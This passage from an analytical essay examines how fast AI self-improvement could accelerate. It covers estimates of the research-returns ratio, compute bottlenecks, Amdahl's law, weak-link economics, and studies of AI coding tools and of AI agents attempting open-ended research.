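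3. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a constant workforce improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, a constant workforce adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.
4. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1 − β + λ).
5. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

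Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last, if β = 1 | Time for endless doublings | The same comparison, if λ = 1 | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half as long | 12 months | 71% as long | About 20 months |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | About 46 months | 89% as long | About 55 months |
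| 1 | Equally long | No limit | Equally long | No limit |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | No limit | 19% longer | No limit |

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but the pace also depends on λ and β separately. The first row with β = 1 is a convenient example rather than a likely one, because it requires λ = 2, meaning twice as many researchers would get four times as much done. Eth and Davidson's examples ignore duplicated work, which sets λ at 1.

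An observer would struggle at first to tell the last row from the second. With β = 1, efficiency grows 3.7-fold in the first year if r is 0.8 and 4.5-fold if r is 1.2. After three years, the figures are 24-fold and about 1,800-fold.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research, because r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They need to know how fast a kind of software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software.

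| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from less data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for large sets of logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson calculated the last by dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advise treating the result with great caution. Even the vision estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, and it concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the computing power needed to run one.

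Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgment. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting gains that multiply the benefit of better training, such as methods that make a finished model work faster. They allow up to another doubling for new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

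That range includes both a slowdown and an explosion, so the estimates don't settle the question. But an explosion is hard to dismiss, because most of the central estimates from human research are above 1. All of the estimates are compatible with Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, since the model already includes a positive β.

Progress could be very fast at first even if it later slowed. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson guess that so many automated researchers might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were only 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but efficiency would still grow about thirtyfold within a year.

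Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress such a burst might bring. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, when computing power was also growing.

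Besides r, Davidson and Houlden's model depends on the initial speed-up, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. That distance is the weakest input. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors explained that it came from asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The forecast also isn't independent support for Eth and Davidson's estimates of r, because both papers draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

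### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers learn which methods work by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A million automated researchers who share the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well labor can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies labor by a thousand while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, economists' usual formula gives these results.

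| Elasticity of substitution | Total research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0 (labor is useless without more experiments) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |
| Unlimited (labor can fully replace experiments) | About 500 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the total. An elasticity below 1 would therefore end an explosion early, whatever the value of r was when people did the research.

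Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One obstacle is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If small experiments are informative, better efficiency lets a company run more of them on the same chips. But if only experiments close to full size are informative, the computing each one needs may rise with the size of the models and cancel that gain.

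Eth and Davidson give several reasons why small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully, find bugs before starting it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They might concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as better prompts and better software around a finished model.

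These are plausible ways to save computing power, but the GPT-4 example is about predicting a larger model's performance, which is easier than discovering a method that works only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models and by only 1.5 times at small scale. Many improvements therefore seem to depend on having more computing power to use them.

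Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency adds nothing once it exceeds computing power. With 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 100. In that case, efficiency could grow explosively without making the best model any better.

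However, the evidence may also reflect companies' incentives. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that worked well on a fixed number. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different improvements, and past data can't show how many they would find.

A company could test substitution directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

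### The time each round takes

In the formula for A, every improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model and put it to work before that model can help design another, and training the most powerful models has taken months.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and efficiency improves thirtyfold, developers could cut the next run to a third of that time and still make the system ten times larger.

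Forethought's analysis shows that this answer requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year, but rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, have no finite total, even though they also shrink toward zero.

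An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but a new method of pretraining takes months and new chip-making technology may take decades. Forethought thinks that the quickest improvements would soon run out unless the slower ones continued. Its paper therefore describes an explosion in phases. First, AI shortens the rounds of improvement until they reach some minimum length. Growth then continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and efficiency finally levels off.

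*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise separates the delay from the gain that AI brings to research and from the growing difficulty of each advance. Confusing them can make a strong but slow loop look weak. An example is a loop that doubles efficiency every ten years without added effort.

A hard takeoff is still possible with a minimum delay, because efficiency could double every month. The delay does rule out an infinite explosion, but hardly anyone expects one. Forethought adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, because a decade of progress would then take a year.

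### The loop in 2026

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. To test for it, they trace the effect of one doubling of efficiency around the loop.

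1. Doubling efficiency raises a model by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of many benchmarks. This assumes that better methods help as much as an equal increase in computing power.
2. A more capable model makes research more productive, by an unknown amount per point.
3. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency. In other words, r is 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have each grown about threefold a year.

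The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They compare this with early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. The best Claude models gained 16 points over the period, so a fourfold improvement comes to about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it was probably getting stronger.

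This is consistent with Eth and Davidson's toy model, which assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, because AI does all the research. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency multiplies effort by only about 1.5. The loop could therefore cross the threshold as companies automate more of the work, even if r stays at 1.

The conclusion is sensitive to rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold efficiency growth a year, but they also cite one of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure in the same calculation raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Other corrections have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI systems that write code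 grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still matter a lot. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another of about 0.32%, and so on. Together these gains total about 2.3%, so in the long run progress would be more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback. This sum plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, but each part of it is measurable in principle. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is therefore compatible with a loop that hasn't crossed the threshold. If the loop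 crossed it, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Most of the evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from people copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents writing and editing whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The second figure is more relevant, because more code need not mean more discoveries. But outsiders can't easily check either figure, and choosing the better next step is only part of research.

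An outside test gave a less impressive result. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing. With help from two of the most active human contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed, though it considers that estimate very uncertain. The AI models found their first improvements more cheaply than people would, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the models' progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people continued to make gains.

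In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It quickly clears the fruit within its reach, and more hours of picking then bring in almost nothing. A company can get a large one-time saving from the robot without starting a feedback loop. But a later model may reach higher branches, so the test doesn't show where the limit will be a year from now. NanoGPT's volunteers had also made dozens of improvements before the models began, so fewer easy ones were left.

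Naam found that OpenAI's systems improved slowly at real research tasks between June and October 2026, which also counts against a runaway loop at that company. The finding doesn't rule out one at Anthropic, and a few months may be too short to tell a slow loop from a weak one.

### What fixed tasks leave unmeasured

Measuring efficiency removes some of the difficulties with Bostrom's equation. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation uses the Epoch index, but the answer doesn't depend on the index's units. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, doubling efficiency would add nine points instead of 4.5, each point would add about half as much research, and the loop would be just as strong.

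Estimates of AI progress still depend on which task is measured. Over the periods that OpenAI and Epoch AI studied, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition, every eight months for language models, every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Eth and Davidson rely most on language models because they expect those to become the automated researchers. Other people can dispute that expectation with evidence, unlike a preference for one mental skill over another.

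The choice of measure can still mislead. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that once companies see that a test is within reach, they concentrate on it, and the cost of passing it falls sharply. Efficiency on that test may therefore rise a hundredfold without a similar gain in research or anything else.

Comparing better researchers with more researchers is harder. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total output of thought as much as doubling efficiency would. This requires an exchange rate between quality and quantity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from two earlier studies that one more point on the Epoch index is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of a model. Over 16 points, that compounds to between 11 and about 120 times as many copies. The range is wide because the two studies used different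 tasks and different generations of models. Some problems may also be beyond any number of copies of a weaker model, as Yudkowsky argued about chimpanzees, and no exchange rate applies to those.

In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps improve algorithms, and broad capability determines what AI can do for the economy. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so it could speed up while broad capability kept improving at its old pace. They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because companies can automatically check whether an algorithm is faster but not whether a model has good judgment. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. Narrow progress might still spread to broad capability, for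 example if automated researchers found a way for models to learn from much less data.

An explosion in one measure need not appear in another. Forethought's paper shows that if a measure grows to infinity, so does its logarithm. But the explosion may not show up in a measure that has a maximum, as in Hutter's chess world. Suppose an AI makes a mistake once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. The number of tasks between mistakes can grow without limit, while the share of tasks it gets right goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%. METR's time horizon resembles the number of tasks between mistakes. If it became infinite, AI could do tasks like METR's at any length without failing, yet it might still need far more examples than a person to learn anything new.

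## How uneven abilities affect the speed of takeoff

An AI could complete every task like METR's without a mistake and still lack some skill that a laboratory or company needs. People would have to supply that skill at human speed. The same would be true of any system with the mixed abilities of Schneider's savants.

Uneven abilities can lead to opposite conclusions about the speed of takeoff. The bottleneck argument is that takeoff will be slow because the weakest necessary skill limits progress, however good AI becomes at everything else. The late-jump argument is that AI's progress in other skills won't show in its results while a necessary skill is missing. Results will therefore rise suddenly when AI gains the last skill, even if each skill improved smoothly.

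Neither argument requires a common scale of intelligence or a choice of weights for different abilities, because nothing makes up for failing at a necessary step. One can instead judge each necessary task separately, by whether AI can do it well enough.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his law to people working with AI. If AI does a share p of the work, and does it s times faster than people, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

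1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work at 100 times human speed. AI finishes its part in 0.9 hours, but people still need ten hours for the rest. The project therefore takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about nine times.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
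| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 909 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

In the 90% row, making AI a hundred times faster raises the speed-up only from nine to ten, which supports the bottleneck argument. The bottom row supports the late-jump argument, because going from 90% to 100% multiplies the speed by 11 in the column with slower AI and by 1,000 in the column with faster AI. As AI gets faster at the tasks it can already do, further gains become harder to notice, but they make the final rise bigger.

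The shares in this table are based on the hours that people used to spend on each task, whereas Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value. Hours are easy to count, but a task that people do quickly gets a small share even if it is essential. For example, a manager might take five minutes to approve a project that would otherwise stop.

Whether smooth progress ends in a jump depends on how AI takes over the last tasks. If AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year, at 100 times human speed, the overall speed-up is about 2 times after five years, 9 times after nine years and 100 times after ten. But if the share left to people halves each year, the speed-up grows quickly without a jump at the end, going from about 2 times in the first year to 4, 7, 14, 24 and 39 in the next five, and then leveling off toward 100.

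### Weak links in the economy

Economists call necessary tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes a model in which people or machines can do each task, but plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another, so total output stays finite even if output on most tasks is infinite.

Jones and Tonetti use the model to ask what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never automated another task. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, which means that most of the gain came from automating more tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks already automated. The estimate depends on when businesses automated each task. Jones and Tonetti got those dates from an AI research tool, and they call this measurement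 "heroic".

In one set of forecasts, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last tasks holding back production. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise argues that automating the last tasks is worth much more than automating earlier ones, because it removes the final bottlenecks. It describes a case of full automation without explosive growth as hard to construct.

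People who agree about weak links can still reach different conclusions about takeoff, because they may disagree about when, or whether, AI will do the last tasks.

### What changes when people adapt

Amdahl's law assumes that people can move to the work that remains. Imagine a company where 90 people write code and ten review it, and AI takes over the writing. If all 90 writers can become reviewers, the company can review ten times as much code. If none of them can, and the reviewers were already busy, output doesn't rise.

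The law also assumes that no task can stand in for another. In practice, a company might run many more automatic tests and need less review. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most that a fixed group of researchers could achieve with unlimited AI help on a share a of the tasks:

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times their original output.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between labor and experiments as before. When σ is zero, the formula gives Amdahl's limit for infinitely fast AI.

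| Elasticity of substitution | Limit when AI does 90% | Limit when AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 366 | About 134,000 |

Output would reach these limits only if AI labor were unlimited. In Tadepalli's model, research output can never exceed the combined labor of people and AI, and the number of chips limits how much labor AI can supply. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI supplies 100 times as much labor as the researchers. Output is then 55 times the original when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 101 times when it can do 99%. Automating the last 1% adds nothing, because output already equals the combined labor. Easy substitution therefore weakens both arguments, because the missing skill holds output back less and gaining it raises output less.

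Tadepalli takes his central value of 0.61 from an economic model of automation, but allows anything from zero to 0.83. At zero, AI that does 90% of research speeds it up at most tenfold, while at 0.61 the limit is about 370-fold, so a forecast about bottlenecks can depend almost entirely on this number.

Companies can also skip tasks. If the people in the 100-hour project drop half of their remaining ten hours of work, the speed-up rises from nine to 17. Companies can take on larger jobs, too. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, is based on the observation that computer users with more processors often tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory might keep its human work the same and run a thousand versions of each experiment, though its gain would depend on whether it learns anything from the extra versions.

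AI may gain the last skills it lacks at different times. Suppose the tenth of the work that AI cannot yet do consists of five equal tasks. AI learns them one after another, and does each task it has learned 100 times as fast as humans. The overall speed-up rises from 9 times to 11, 14, 20, 34 and then 100. The last step still triples the speed, but learning all five tasks at once would multiply it by eleven. If AI learned the tasks two years apart, people would have eight years of growing warning between the first and the last.

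They might not stay two years apart, though. If the work is AI research, each speed-up helps researchers find the next missing skill. At nine times the old pace, nine years of research takes one year. The bottleneck argument is strongest when more research doesn't help to produce the missing skill.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

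They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Increase after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The gain from using AI to write code shrinks at each stage because people still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues find that the pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. If the two start out equally important and the human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. In the same model, the limit disappears once AI does every stage without human review.

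These figures are good evidence that bottlenecks exist now, but they don't show how long the bottlenecks will last. The comparison wasn't a randomized trial, and developers who adopt AI may have been about to take on more work anyway. Eastwood also notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% figure therefore reflects a step the tools weren't designed to take.

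A company can rearrange its work around such a step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before merging.

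By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Not all of this increase came from AI. A study by He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods estimated that adoption raised output by an average of about 14% and 18%, but neither result was conclusive.

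Checking soon became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Instead of waiting for them, the company changed how it reviewed code:

- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

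The share of merged changes that developers had to undo did not rise. So the company eased the review bottleneck within months, partly by automating review and partly by doing less of it. This is evidence against treating the human share of a job as fixed. But faults that make code harder to maintain can take years to appear, and He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code achieved.

The setting was also unusually favorable, with no limit on spending for AI tools, and he and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain from adopting AI was about 44% in newer codebases and only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

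### Research without the researcher

AI can already review code, at least roughly, but AI research may require skills that current systems lack. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

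Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, without its findings. They had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional credit for running experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

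Most of the agents' failures were errors of judgment. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

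Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since overtaken the models in the test. The result still shows how uneven research ability can be, because an agent can do nearly all the hours of work that go into a paper and produce something that nobody wants to publish.

Such an agent can still be useful to a company, which would keep the human researcher that the test removed. If choosing questions and judging results take a tenth of her time, then by Amdahl's law agents could still speed up her work about ninefold. She would then be the bottleneck, until an agent had her judgment too.

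A company might also need less of that judgment than a conference does. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress in leading AI systems depends on open-ended research and how much depends on improving a number that a computer can check. If most of it depends on improving such a number, developers could skip much of the work that the agents did badly.

### When the last obstacle is not a skill

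The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the NeurIPS test, think that most of the delay will come from outside AI systems. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took time to transform society. They separate three stages, each with its own pace: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them.

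Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields it lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen. In an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan cited OpenAI figures showing that fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying customers had been using ChatGPT's reasoning models on a given day.

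Real-world trials also take time, as Kelly argued. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test. An AI that designs it instantly would make the whole process only 11% faster. A more intelligent AI might choose better drugs and waste fewer trials, but each trial would take as long as before. This version of the bottleneck argument is harder to reverse, because gaining the last missing skill may not remove the delay.

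Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI that improves itself to be an exception. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give reasons it might be. AI research is mostly digital, and many of its results are easy to measure. A company can put a better system to work on its own research almost immediately, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator's approval. It also knows its own working methods better than anyone else. The writers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know this work well but also have an interest in how people see it.

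The reply is convincing about adoption inside AI companies. The company that He and colleagues studied may have moved more slowly than its managers hoped, but it doubled its pull requests in ten months rather than decades. AI companies still face some delays. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and experiments compete for a limited number of chips.

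The reply is much weaker evidence that the rest of the world would change quickly. Its writers accept that even systems that outperform people at everything might not greatly speed up other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI will change hospitals slowly, even if they are wrong to expect the same of AI laboratories. In that case AI abilities would grow rapidly inside a few companies, and most people would see little of it at first.

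Slow adoption may also delay the harms of AI less than its benefits. The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward. Production needs every link in the chain to work, but breaking just one can be enough to cause great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

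### Facts about the last skills

Whether takeoff is slow or comes as a late jump depends less on how good AI is overall than on what it still can't do.

| Question about the remaining work | Favors a slow takeoff | Favors a late jump |
|---|---|---|
| How does the human share shrink? | It stays large for many years | It falls to zero in one step |
| Do the missing skills have a common cause? | Each needs separate work | One improvement supplies them all |
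| Can developers train AI to do it? | Success is hard to check | A computer can check success |
| Can AI do it cheaply? | Each hour costs more than a person's | Developers can run many copies at once |
| Is it a skill at all? | It is a wait, such as a drug trial | It is a skill that AI can learn |

The evidence is mixed on whether the skills have a common cause. Thompson, a journalist, quotes Chollet's claim that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision, not even translation. If the same weakness, such as poor judgment about when work is good enough, holds AI back in all these jobs, fixing it could let AI do many of them at once. But if translators and customer service staff are filling different gaps, AI will take over the jobs one at a time. The second case is more likely in Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers improve each ability separately.

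In the NeurIPS test, the AI reviewers never clearly passed the agents' drafts in self-reviews, even though the agents couldn't use the criticism well. Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers can recognize good research or would reject everything. If AI can recognize good research before it can produce it, developers could use its judgments to train AI to do better research, perhaps quickly.

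Tadepalli tries to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. He assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. A human share of 10% would fall to about 0.6% after three doublings, which would take 13 months at the rate he uses.

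In his model, AI never does quite all of the research, so there is no final task whose automation would cause a sudden jump. Progress can still speed up without limit if the human share of the research shrinks fast enough and AI also becomes cheaper to run. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. In 80% of the simulations, the cost of AI labor limited progress more than missing skills did.

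That would weaken the bottleneck argument, but the method assumes away most of the unevenness because ranking every task by length puts all research skills on a single scale. The agents in the NeurIPS test failed because they couldn't tell that their work wasn't good enough, not because a task was too long. They finished early, with money left over. If judgment improves more slowly than time horizons, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

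A list of the remaining tasks would be better evidence than their lengths. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its own research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only the totals. The full list, updated every few months, would show whether human work is shrinking across all the tasks or becoming concentrated in a few that AI still can't do.
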